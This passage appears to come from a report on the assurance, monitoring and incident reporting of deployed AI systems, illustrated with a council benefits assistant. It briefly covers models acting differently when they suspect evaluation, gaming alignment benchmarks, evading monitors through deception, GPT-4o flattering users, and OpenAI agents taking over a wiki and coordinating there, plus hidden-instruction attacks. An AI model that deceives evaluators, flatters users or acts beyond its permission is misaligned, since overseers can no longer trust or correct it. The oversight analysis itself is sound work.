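| The assistant uses the current benefit rules | A named official reports every change | The official may be away | A deputy has the same duty |

The second rebuttal is still unanswered, and it could change the failure rate the assistant must meet. If half of the wrongly refused residents gave up, that rate would have to be below 1 in 1,500, and the developer would need 4,500 trials without a failure to show it. The council could ask for those trials or add a safeguard, such as an adviser who catches wrong refusals. If the adviser caught four out of five, the required rate would be 1 in 300, which the existing 2,250 trials support. A report that gave only the test score would not have shown the council this choice.

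The main objection to assurance cases is that the author is arguing for release. The developer who wants to sell the assistant also chooses the claims and gathers the evidence. Even an honest author may stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete, and a neat table can make weak evidence look stronger than it is.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that a developer will argue for its product anyway, and that an assurance case at least exposes the argument to criticism. An opponent can challenge one line of the table instead of a general claim that the product is safe. The council can also assign the rebuttals to people who did not build the assistant, and give any unanswered ones to the official who decides whether to release it.

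This reply is persuasive about weaknesses in the argument but less so about omissions. A reviewer could accept every line of the table and never learn that 11 of 40 residents misread a deadline, because the case covers only wrong refusals. Reviewers should therefore list the harms they expect before reading the developer's case.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Some AI companies now publish arguments of this kind about their most capable models. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes an argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One of the argument's eight main claims is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

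Several modest reasons can together justify a more confident conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. If one hidden flaw in Anthropic's methods could undermine all four smaller claims, having four of them would add little. Anthropic lists limitations of its own argument, and the report includes a review by Claude, but a review by the company's own model is hardly external.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) challenged Anthropic's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they wrote for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate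 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reasons for a conclusion affect how long it will hold. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, the company needs a new argument when it builds a more capable model. If the benefit assistant were within the council's limit only because advisers checked its answers, the council would have to reconsider the release before cutting the number of advisers.

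Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after receiving its comments. Still, a veto weakens any such arrangement, because readers may never learn about reviews that a company blocks.

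An outside challenge can also change a case. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the argument in Anthropic's February report about the risks of models automating research and development. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had considered only the evidence in that report. It later updated its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

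Anthropic gave reviewers at METR extensive non-public data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two careful readers can therefore agree about the level of risk and still disagree about whether a system has crossed a threshold, and precise wording makes such disagreements easier to settle.

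Some models suspect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. METR (2026) warned in March that this "evaluation awareness" could have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing safety cases is premature. AI companies do not usually make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark could simply mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark.

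Anthropic partly addresses this criticism by numbering its claims, so reviewers can see where to direct their objections. But it is hard to say what result would disprove a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely". The council can be more exact, because five wrongful refusals of eligible residents in the next 750 representative trials would be strong evidence that the true rate of wrongful refusals was not below 1 in 750, and a good reason for the council to withdraw its approval.

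## Monitoring a released product and testing it again

The council approved the benefit assistant based on tests run before its release. To find out whether those results still hold, the council has to monitor the assistant, which means measuring its performance while residents use it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, point out that even the most rigorous testing before release doesn't always predict how an AI model will perform in real use.

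### Why test results expire

Drift is a change after release in how well a system performs or in the conditions its performance depends on. It has three common causes.

First, the inputs can shift. Suppose the assistant gives wrong answers to 1% of ordinary questions and 11% of questions about irregular income, and one question in ten is about irregular income. Its overall error rate is 2%. A large local employer then closes, many residents take casual work, and the share of questions about irregular income rises to one in five. The overall error rate rises to 3%, although the assistant is no worse at either kind of question.

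Users' behaviour can also change. In the first months, many residents compare the assistant's answers with the council's web page. A year later they trust the assistant and have stopped checking, so the same number of wrong answers leads to more missed deadlines. One participant in a NIST workshop called this sort of change "interpretive drift".

Finally, suppliers can change the underlying model. The firm that supplies the assistant's language model might replace it with a version that is better on average but tends to leave exceptions out of its summaries. Self-employed residents would then start getting incomplete answers, even though the developer had changed nothing.

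The council needs a different method to detect each cause. A computer can count the topics residents ask about, which would reveal the rise in questions about irregular income without anyone marking an answer. To learn whether residents have stopped checking, the council has to ask them. To detect changes by the supplier, the developer can ask the assistant the same 50 questions every night and look for a sudden difference in the answers.

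The correct answer can change too, as it did when the government raised the income limit in April. None of these methods would reliably detect such a change, so the council still needs the official who reports rule changes.

### NIST's study of monitoring

Rao and colleagues wrote AI 800-4 for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which published the report in March 2026. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 experts from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 participants from NIST's AI consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others that participants suggested or that the first 23 cited.

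Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme and arrived at six categories of monitoring. Early on, the team had also asked three language models to propose categories from the papers' abstracts. The table lists NIST's question for each category and a measure that would suit the benefit assistant.

| Category | NIST's question | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of a weekly sample of answers that contain an error |
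| Operations | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Minutes per month when the assistant is offline or takes over ten seconds to reply |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Share of residents who can correctly say what they must do next |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Number of attempts to extract other residents' data, and how many succeed |
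| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Number of conversations still stored after the 30-day limit |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Share of eligible users who go on to claim, by language and type of household |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, which gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored. The study is more useful for finding problems than for estimating how common they are, because most participants already worked on the subject. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes.

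The most general gap was a lack of trusted standards. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how much a measurement could change before someone should act, and what they should do then. They also lacked ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to compare a system's outputs with. The council would have this problem with eligibility. It finds out whether a resident qualifies only when it decides a claim, so it has no correct answer for residents who never apply.

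Other gaps concerned access to information. To explain one wrong answer, someone might need records from three organisations: the council's website log, the developer's record of which rule the search component found, and the supplier's record of which model version produced the answer. The conversations may also contain details of residents' debts that the council can't freely share. Participants also worried about staff who use AI services on personal accounts. If a benefits adviser pastes a difficult case into a chatbot on a personal account, the council's monitoring won't detect it.

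Delays and cost were further barriers. One participant complained of waiting months for permission to begin field studies that were exempt from human-subjects rules, and others said that customers might not pay for monitoring as an extra feature. Monitoring could fail to reveal a model's deliberate deception if the model recognizes that it is being evaluated. Participants also wanted better ways to report and share incidents.

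Rao and colleagues document these problems but don't offer solutions. They list how often to monitor as an open question, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

### Monitoring duties in the AI Act and the NIST framework

Article 72 of the AI Act will make monitoring a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems.

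The provider must base this work on a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. Providers of medical devices and other products that already have such plans under other EU laws may add the AI elements to those plans if the protection is equivalent. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for the uses in Annex III. A developer that waits for the template will have little time to set up the logs and sampling it requires.

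The Act requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but doesn't specify how many answers to check or how often. A high-risk version of the benefit assistant would therefore need more monitoring than a simple sorting program. The data may come from deployers or other sources. This matters because the council, as the deployer, rather than the developer, sees what happens to residents after a conversation.

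The NIST framework has similar provisions. Measure 2.4 covers monitoring the system in use, and Manage 3.2 covers monitoring rented models. Manage 4.1 calls for the organisation to make and carry out a monitoring plan, with ways to collect input from users, let people appeal or override a result, respond to incidents, manage changes and shut the system down.

NIST's list covers more of what should happen after a bad result. Article 72 focuses on whether the product still complies, while under Manage 4.1 the council would decide in advance who can switch the assistant off.

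### How many answers to check

Suppose the benefit assistant gives 10,000 answers a week and 2% of them contain an error. Officers mark a random sample each week. The council wants an alarm if the error rate rises to 3%, which would mean an extra 100 wrong answers a week.

Even if nothing has changed, the number of errors in the sample will vary from week to week. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation, which for *n* answers with an error rate of *p* is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). With 500 answers and a rate of 2%, the council should expect 10 errors, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3.1. It sets the alarm two standard deviations above the expected number, at 16.3. Since errors are counted in whole numbers, the alarm sounds at 17 errors.

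| | 500 answers a week | 2,000 answers a week |
|---|---|---|
| Errors expected at the old rate of 2% | 10 | 40 |
| Standard deviation at 2% | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Errors that set off the alarm | 17 or more | 53 or more |
| Errors expected at the new rate of 3% | 15 | 60 |
| Standard deviation at 3% | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Chance of an alarm in a week at 3% | About 33% | About 84% |
| Chance of a false alarm in a week at 2% | About 3% | About 3% |

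The smaller sample fails to reveal the rise in two weeks out of three because the expected number of errors at the new rate is 15, and the alarm doesn't sound until 17. With 2,000 answers, the expected number is 60 and the alarm sounds at 53, so officers would miss the rise only if the sample had unusually few errors. The chances in the table come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors.

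If the council marked 500 answers a week, it would wait three weeks on average for an alarm, with a 20% chance of no alarm in the first four weeks. But marking 2,000 answers a week would take 200 hours if two officers each spent three minutes on every answer, which is full-time work for about five people.

A cheaper option is to mark 500 answers a week and add up the results every four weeks. The council would then have an 84% chance of detecting the rise at the end of each four-week period. Four separate weekly alarms would together have about an 80% chance, but would produce a false alarm in about one period in ten, compared with about one in 37 for the combined total. With only a four-week total, a sudden, serious fault could go unnoticed for most of a month, so the council should also keep a weekly alarm for large increases.

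The alarm is also reliable only if the council knows the old rate. If the true rate had been 2.5% from the start, the 500-answer alarm would sound about one week in eight even if nothing had changed, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. The council should therefore measure the baseline on real conversations during the first weeks after release, when it has the most reason to mark a large sample anyway.

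Sampling by language can help too. Suppose 8% of conversations are in the council's second language, and the error rate in those doubles from 12.5% to 25%. That alone would raise the overall rate from 2% to 3%. A weekly sample of 100 answers in the second language would catch the increase about nine times in ten, while 500 answers from all conversations would catch it one time in three. The council should sample the groups it is most worried about separately, although a sample from one group won't reveal a fault that affects only the others.

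Automation is another way to save staff time. NIST's workshop participants asked how to combine human review with "LLM-as-a-judge" methods, in which one language model marks another's answers. Suppose a marking program flags 70% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. If it reads all 10,000 answers each week, it should flag about 630 when the error rate is 2% and 695 when it is 3%. An alarm set two standard deviations above 630 would have about a 75% chance of detecting the rise in any given week. This is much more reliable than marking 500 answers by hand, even though most of the flagged answers are correct. However, an update to the marking program could also change the number of flags, so officers would still have to check a sample of its decisions.

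The council should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. For example, officers could mark another 500 answers within two days and, in the meantime, send questions on the worst-affected topic to an adviser.

### Which changes need new tests

Monitoring may detect a harmful change only after residents have seen the results. The developer or the council can test a planned change before making it. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, distinguishes changes to the model, to the rest of the system, to its safeguards and to the organisation around it. The council and the developer could use these four categories to agree in advance which changes call for which tests.

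| What changes | Example | Tests worth repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer moves to a newer language model | The full round |
| Rest of the system | The assistant can now read letters that residents upload | Accuracy on scanned letters, and attacks that hide instructions in a letter |
| Safeguards | The assistant passes fewer doubtful cases to advisers | Rate of wrong refusals, and a review of the cases it kept |
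| Organisation | The council halves the number of advisers who check answers | Share of wrong answers that the remaining advisers catch |

The last change is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. If busy advisers catch two of every five wrong refusals instead of four, the number they miss triples.

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

Schnurr explains that the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

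The European Commission's *Article 43* page, whose text predates the July 2026 amendments, adds that the provider needs a new assessment even if only the current deployer will keep using the system. For systems that continue to learn in use, it does not treat changes to the system and its performance as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

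Changes of purpose are often the easiest to classify. Suppose a council buys a high-risk version of the assistant that tells caseworkers whether a resident qualifies for housing benefit, then starts using it to decide who qualifies for emergency medical care, which the developer never assessed it for. This would probably be a substantial modification, and under the Act the council would become the provider of the modified system and take on the provider's duties.

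Changes to the model are harder to classify. In one of Schnurr's invented cases, a vendor sells a tool that screens job applications and replaces its underlying model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update. In another case, the employer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

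The provider can therefore reduce its later work by making the first assessment broad. A useful plan would state which tests a new language model must take and what results it must achieve. A plan that said only "we may replace the language model" would be convenient for the assistant's developer, but the council could not learn from it whether the replacement was safe. For decisions about public benefits, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a vague plan could go unchallenged by any outside assessor before the product goes on sale.

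Schnurr also describes a problem that arises when several AI systems work together. In a hypothetical hospital, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer data, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward system was designed around the old estimates, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has modified it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. Monitoring interactions, as Article 72 requires, could reveal the problem, but only after it had begun to affect patients.

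After a substantial modification, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change doesn't affect, according to the Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, which Schnurr cites. He wants the Commission to add criteria and lists of examples for AI, as regulators have done for medical software. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines when he wrote in June 2026. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series that includes his paper. They would benefit from predictable rules, but so would a council that wanted to know whether changing a setting would make it a provider.

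### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for planned changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a medical device that uses AI. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new marketing application for each one. The FDA (2024) announced its final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

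In a plan, the manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assesses their likely benefits and risks. The FDA doesn't regulate housing advice, but the assistant's developer could write a similar plan for moving to a newer language model.

| Part of the plan | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Planned modification | Replace the language model with a newer version from the same supplier, at most twice a year. The assistant's purpose and its rules file stay the same. |
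| Test protocol | Put 500 hidden questions to both versions five times. The new version must score at least as well overall and no more than one percentage point lower in either language. It must also make no wrong refusals in 2,250 trials. If it passes, give it 10% of conversations for two weeks. |
| Impact assessment | The new model may write longer answers, so 40 residents repeat the exercise with the posting date. The supplier may withdraw the old model, so the developer arranges for advisers to take over if the new one fails. |

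If the new version scores two points lower in the second language, the developer can't use this plan to release it. The plan also wouldn't cover adding a feature that calculates how much benefit a resident will receive, however well it worked, because the developer hasn't described that modification or a way to test it.

The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan as part of the marketing application, whereas under the EU's approach to public benefits, the provider could both plan the changes and judge whether the plan was adequate. But the FDA does its review before the manufacturer makes the modification. The review's value depends on whether the protocol would stop a bad update, so the protocol's numerical limits matter more than its general description.

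Neither system deals with drift that occurs while the product stays the same. If a large employer closes and residents start asking different questions, a plan for modifications would not apply because the developer has not modified the product. The developer would have to learn of the problem from monitoring.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices also provide some of the best records of what goes wrong after release. In the United States, a recall means a firm removes or corrects a product that violates a law the FDA enforces. This can be as simple as a software fix, and hospitals don't always stop using the device.

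*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) pathway, which doesn't require manufacturers to test devices prospectively on people. The study used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those validated on existing patient data and those validated in a prospective trial.

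Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, with 109 events. Of the recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate that earlier research had found for 510(k) devices in general.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with validated devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device in 2020 or later. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private companies.

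The study can't show that validation would have prevented the recalls, because it was cross-sectional and companies that skip clinical validation may also be less careful in other ways. The analysis also didn't adjust for the number of units sold. Hospitals have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used device, which might partly explain the high figure for public companies. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public reports of validation, couldn't count software updates that nobody labelled as recalls, and had little follow-up on devices cleared after 2022.

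In a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker association. They followed 903 devices from FDA authorisation until a recall or 31 August 2024, and also collected reports of device problems from the FDA and safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Manufacturers recalled 43 of the devices.

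| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw recall rate was three times as high for devices without a clinical study as for devices with one. Much of this difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other device characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% risk of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The hazard ratio for missing information was 1.39, meaning a recall rate about 39% higher at any given time. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, and since a ratio of 1 means no difference, the data are compatible with no effect or with a large one. The researchers counted this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio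 was above 1.

Their method may also have understated the effect. It pulls weak associations towards zero to avoid false findings, and it adjusts for problems that users reported after release. If a manufacturer skips clinical validation and the device is recalled because it causes more problems, adjusting for those problems would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

Hardware was a stronger predictor. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of software-only products, so it is risky to apply the overall recall rates to a product like the benefit assistant. Manufacturers had also recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them, or in use that differed from what the manufacturer expected. This finding may apply better to the assistant.

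The existence of a clinical study is also a crude measure of validation. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), which examined the same 903 devices, found that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had reported clinical performance studies. Only four of those 13 had details of the study's design, and only two had results by age group. A device can therefore count as validated even if nobody outside the company can tell whether the study's patients resembled those in a particular hospital.

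The timing of recalls shows why monitoring should continue after the first few months. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. A quarter of the recalls came within 263 days, and another quarter came after 1,092 days, or about three years. A hospital that stopped monitoring devices a year after authorisation would have missed more than half of the recalls.

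Manufacturers attributed few recalls of AI medical devices to later changes in the product. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the causes that manufacturers gave for 162 recalls of these devices. Software design accounted for 68 of them, or 42%, compared with 7% of recalls among all other 510(k) devices. Changes to the software design and poor control of software changes together accounted for seven, or about 4%, although Chen and colleagues describe the contribution of software changes as substantial.

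That figure could be too low. Manufacturers were still investigating 37 of the recalls, and there was no category for drift, so a firm might record "software design" when a device failed on a new kind of patient. Even so, most of the known causes were faults in the original design or manufacture, and a developer that tested only its updates could easily leave such faults in place.

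## Feedback from users, affected people and incidents

The council can use monitoring to measure how often the assistant gives a wrong answer, but not to find out what a resident did next or how much they lost as a result. It needs feedback for that, meaning information about a system's behaviour or effects that comes from outside the team that built or runs it. Feedback comes in several forms, and each leaves out different information.

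| Kind of feedback | Who gives it | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A user, with one click | Answers that people dislike | Errors that the user believes |
| Complaint | Someone who thinks the system harmed them | What happened after the conversation | People who don't know about the harm or lack the energy to complain |
| Appeal | Someone contesting a decision | Whether that decision was wrong | Errors in the person's favour |
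| Consultation | People the organisation invites | Worries about harm that hasn't happened yet | People who weren't invited |
| Outside flaw report | A researcher, charity or curious user | Faults that others can reproduce | How many users the fault affects |
| Incident report | The developer or deployer | The causes of a serious event | Small harms, and events the organisation would rather not disclose |

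People can't complain about a system they don't know exists. Suppose the council also buys a program that selects some benefit claims for a fraud check, which delays payment by six weeks. A claimant whose money is late will probably blame a backlog. If the program selects too many people with several short-term jobs, the council could receive no complaints about it. It would get more useful feedback if its letters told claimants that a program had selected them and how to object.

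Appeals are also a poor guide to the error rate. If officers decide 2,000 claims, 50 claimants appeal and 20 win, the council knows that at least 20 decisions were wrong. It can't infer the overall error rate from the 40% of appeals that succeeded, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, or from the 1% of all decisions that were overturned, because many people with strong cases never appeal. An officer could re-examine a random sample of 200 decisions that nobody appealed. If ten were wrong, about 100 of the 1,950 decisions without an appeal would probably be wrong.

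### One complaint, from the counter to the test set

In March, a resident asks the assistant whether she must tell the council that her adult son is staying with her. It answers that she can mention this at her yearly review, but the rules require her to report it within one month. In June, the council finds out and asks her to repay €600, and she complains.

Under Govern 5.1, NIST recommends policies to collect, consider, prioritise and integrate feedback from people outside the team. The council takes complaints by telephone and at the counter as well as online, since a resident misled by the website may not want to use it again. A clerk records what the resident asked, what the assistant answered, what she did and what she lost as a result. The only evidence of the conversation is a screenshot on her phone, because the council deleted its record after 30 days, as its contract requires.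 Many residents would not have a screenshot, so the council could offer a copy at the end of each conversation.

Govern 5.2 covers regularly building "adjudicated feedback" into the system's design. Adjudicating a complaint means deciding whether it is justified. A benefits officer compares the screenshot with the rules and finds that the assistant was wrong. The same week, another resident complains that the assistant told him his savings were too high. The officer finds that answer correct, so his complaint is about the law. Without this step, the developer might have changed a correct answer.

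The developer then asks the resident's question in 20 different wordings and gets six wrong answers. An engineer finds in the logs that the phrase "staying with me" leads the search component to a rule about overnight guests. After the engineer corrects the search, the assistant answers all 20 correctly. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, so the developer tries 300 new wordings. Rewording one household's question suits this fault because the wording caused it, but it would be a poor way to measure overall accuracy.

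Measure 3.3 calls for the organisation to integrate complaints and appeals into its evaluation metrics. The council starts to track the share of residents who get correct advice on reporting a change in their household. It also counts justified complaints, but this count can rise even when the assistant improves. Suppose wrong answers harm 100 residents a quarter and 2% of them complain. If the council adds a complaint button that raises the complaint rate to 10%, and the developer halves the number of harmful answers, complaints rise from two to five.

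After removing the resident's personal details, the developer keeps ten of the wordings as a regression test, which it runs on every new version to check whether the old fault has returned. It should keep these questions separate from the 500 that measure accuracy. If every complaint added ten questions to the main set, the set would gradually fill with questions about old faults and stop resembling what residents ask.

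Finally, Manage 4.3 calls for tracking errors, responding to them, recovering from them and telling the people affected. The council apologises to the resident, cancels the repayment and tells her what has changed. The conversations have been deleted, so it can't search them for others who got the same answer. Instead, it contacts everyone who has reported a household change late since March. The developer warns the other councils that use the assistant.

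NIST sets no deadline for any of this. A council could take a year to answer the complaint and still say it follows the framework, so it has to set its own time limits.

### Does feedback reward satisfaction at the expense of safety?

Critics of user feedback object that people reward answers they like, which may not be the answers that keep them safe. Suppose a developer tests two replies to a question about a late form, showing each to 200 residents. One is reassuring, and the other bluntly gives a deadline and a list of documents. The reassuring reply gets 180 thumbs-up clicks and the blunt one gets 156, but only 140 residents who read the reassuring reply send the form in time, compared with 180 who read the blunt one. If the developer went by the ratings, it would choose the worse reply.

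In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Small trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

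The objection therefore holds against using ratings as a training target. It is weaker against feedback in general, because the expert testers also gave feedback, and it was correct. Ratings can still help the council choose which conversations its officers should read. A new version of the assistant should have to pass the tests for wrong refusals before anyone compares its ratings with the old version's.

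Complaints can also distort a design because people who don't know they were harmed don't complain. Suppose that in one quarter the assistant encourages 40 residents who don't qualify for a benefit to apply, and discourages ten who do qualify. The council turns down the 40, and eight of them complain. The ten who qualify don't complain, because they never find out that they could have had the money. A developer who responded only to complaints would make the assistant more discouraging. Complaints would fall, but more eligible households would go without the benefit, which is the harm the council most wants to avoid. Adjudication can't correct this, since all eight complaints are justified, so the council has to look for eligible residents who were discouraged and didn't complain.

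### Structured public feedback

NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI recommends "structured public feedback", in which an organisation chooses whom to ask and how. The profile names three methods: participatory engagement, field testing and red teaming. Participatory engagement includes focus groups, surveys and small studies with users, civil society groups and affected communities. NIST also used field testing and red teaming in its ARIA pilot.

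Feedback can help show whether the system performs as intended and whether other measurements match what people experience. If 92% of ratings are positive, for example, the council could interview 50 randomly chosen users. If nine had misunderstood what to do next, the council would know not to treat the ratings as a measure of good advice. It could also ask a tenants' association to bring together people who had given up on the website, whom a sample of users would miss.

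NIST advises organisations to follow the rules for research on human subjects, including informed consent and payment. Payment matters here because people in debt may not be able to spend an unpaid afternoon at the town hall. But some residents may hesitate to criticise the body that pays part of their rent, so an outside group might get franker answers. The organisation also chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers.

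### Reports from outside researchers

Some useful feedback is unsolicited. A volunteer at a debt charity might notice that the assistant makes mistakes whenever a question mentions two employers. A good report would give the exact questions, the date, the language, the number of attempts and failures, and the possible harm. The council would send the report to the developer, which might find the same fault in the rented model and forward the report to the supplier.

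*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies are far behind the software security field in handling such reports. It proposes a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a coordination centre to pass reports to every company affected, since one flaw can often affect models from several developers. The argument rests largely on a reasonable analogy with software security, but AI flaws are harder to resolve than most software bugs because a developer can rarely prove that a model will never repeat an error.

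A case from 2026 supports the argument for outside reporting. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how researchers found that OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German-language website for two months, writing roughly 18,000 posts and communicating with each other through the site. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged the events, which dated from the spring, attributed them to misalignment and said that the industry should already have agreed on reporting standards. The public learned of the problem from people who had no access to the company's logs, though a single case can't show how often outsiders find problems that developers miss or don't disclose.

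### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns one kind of feedback into a legal duty. Under *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the definition. A serious incident is a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

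- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The Act also sets maximum time limits, counted from the day the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the time limits that a voluntary code of practice sets for those models.

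| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of laws that protect individuals | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

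Suppose a high-risk version of the assistant tells caseworkers who qualifies for housing benefit. On 1 March 2028, a caseworker notices that it rejects applicants of one nationality unusually often. The council informs the developer on 4 March, and by 8 March the developer has found that the system is probably at fault. The developer must then report the incident immediately. If it had still been unsure, the cautious deadline would have been 16 March, 15 days after the caseworker's discovery, because the Act doesn't explain when the deployer's knowledge starts the 15-day period. This would probably count as a serious incident because discrimination breaches fundamental-rights law, whereas a single payment arriving a week late probably would not.

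The provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Rewriting a faulty component might destroy evidence, so the provider should save a copy of the system and notify the authority before changing anything. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

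Article 73 formally applied from 2 August 2026. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list it among the parts with later dates. But providers probably have nothing to report under it until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, because the July amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on the duty by 2 August 2025, but published a draft that September, with a reporting template. The European Commission (2025) aims to align the scheme with the incident reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) where possible. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that the regime is lighter for sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure. Providers there would report only breaches of fundamental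 rights under Article 73 and everything else under their own sector's rules.

### When the test is the incident

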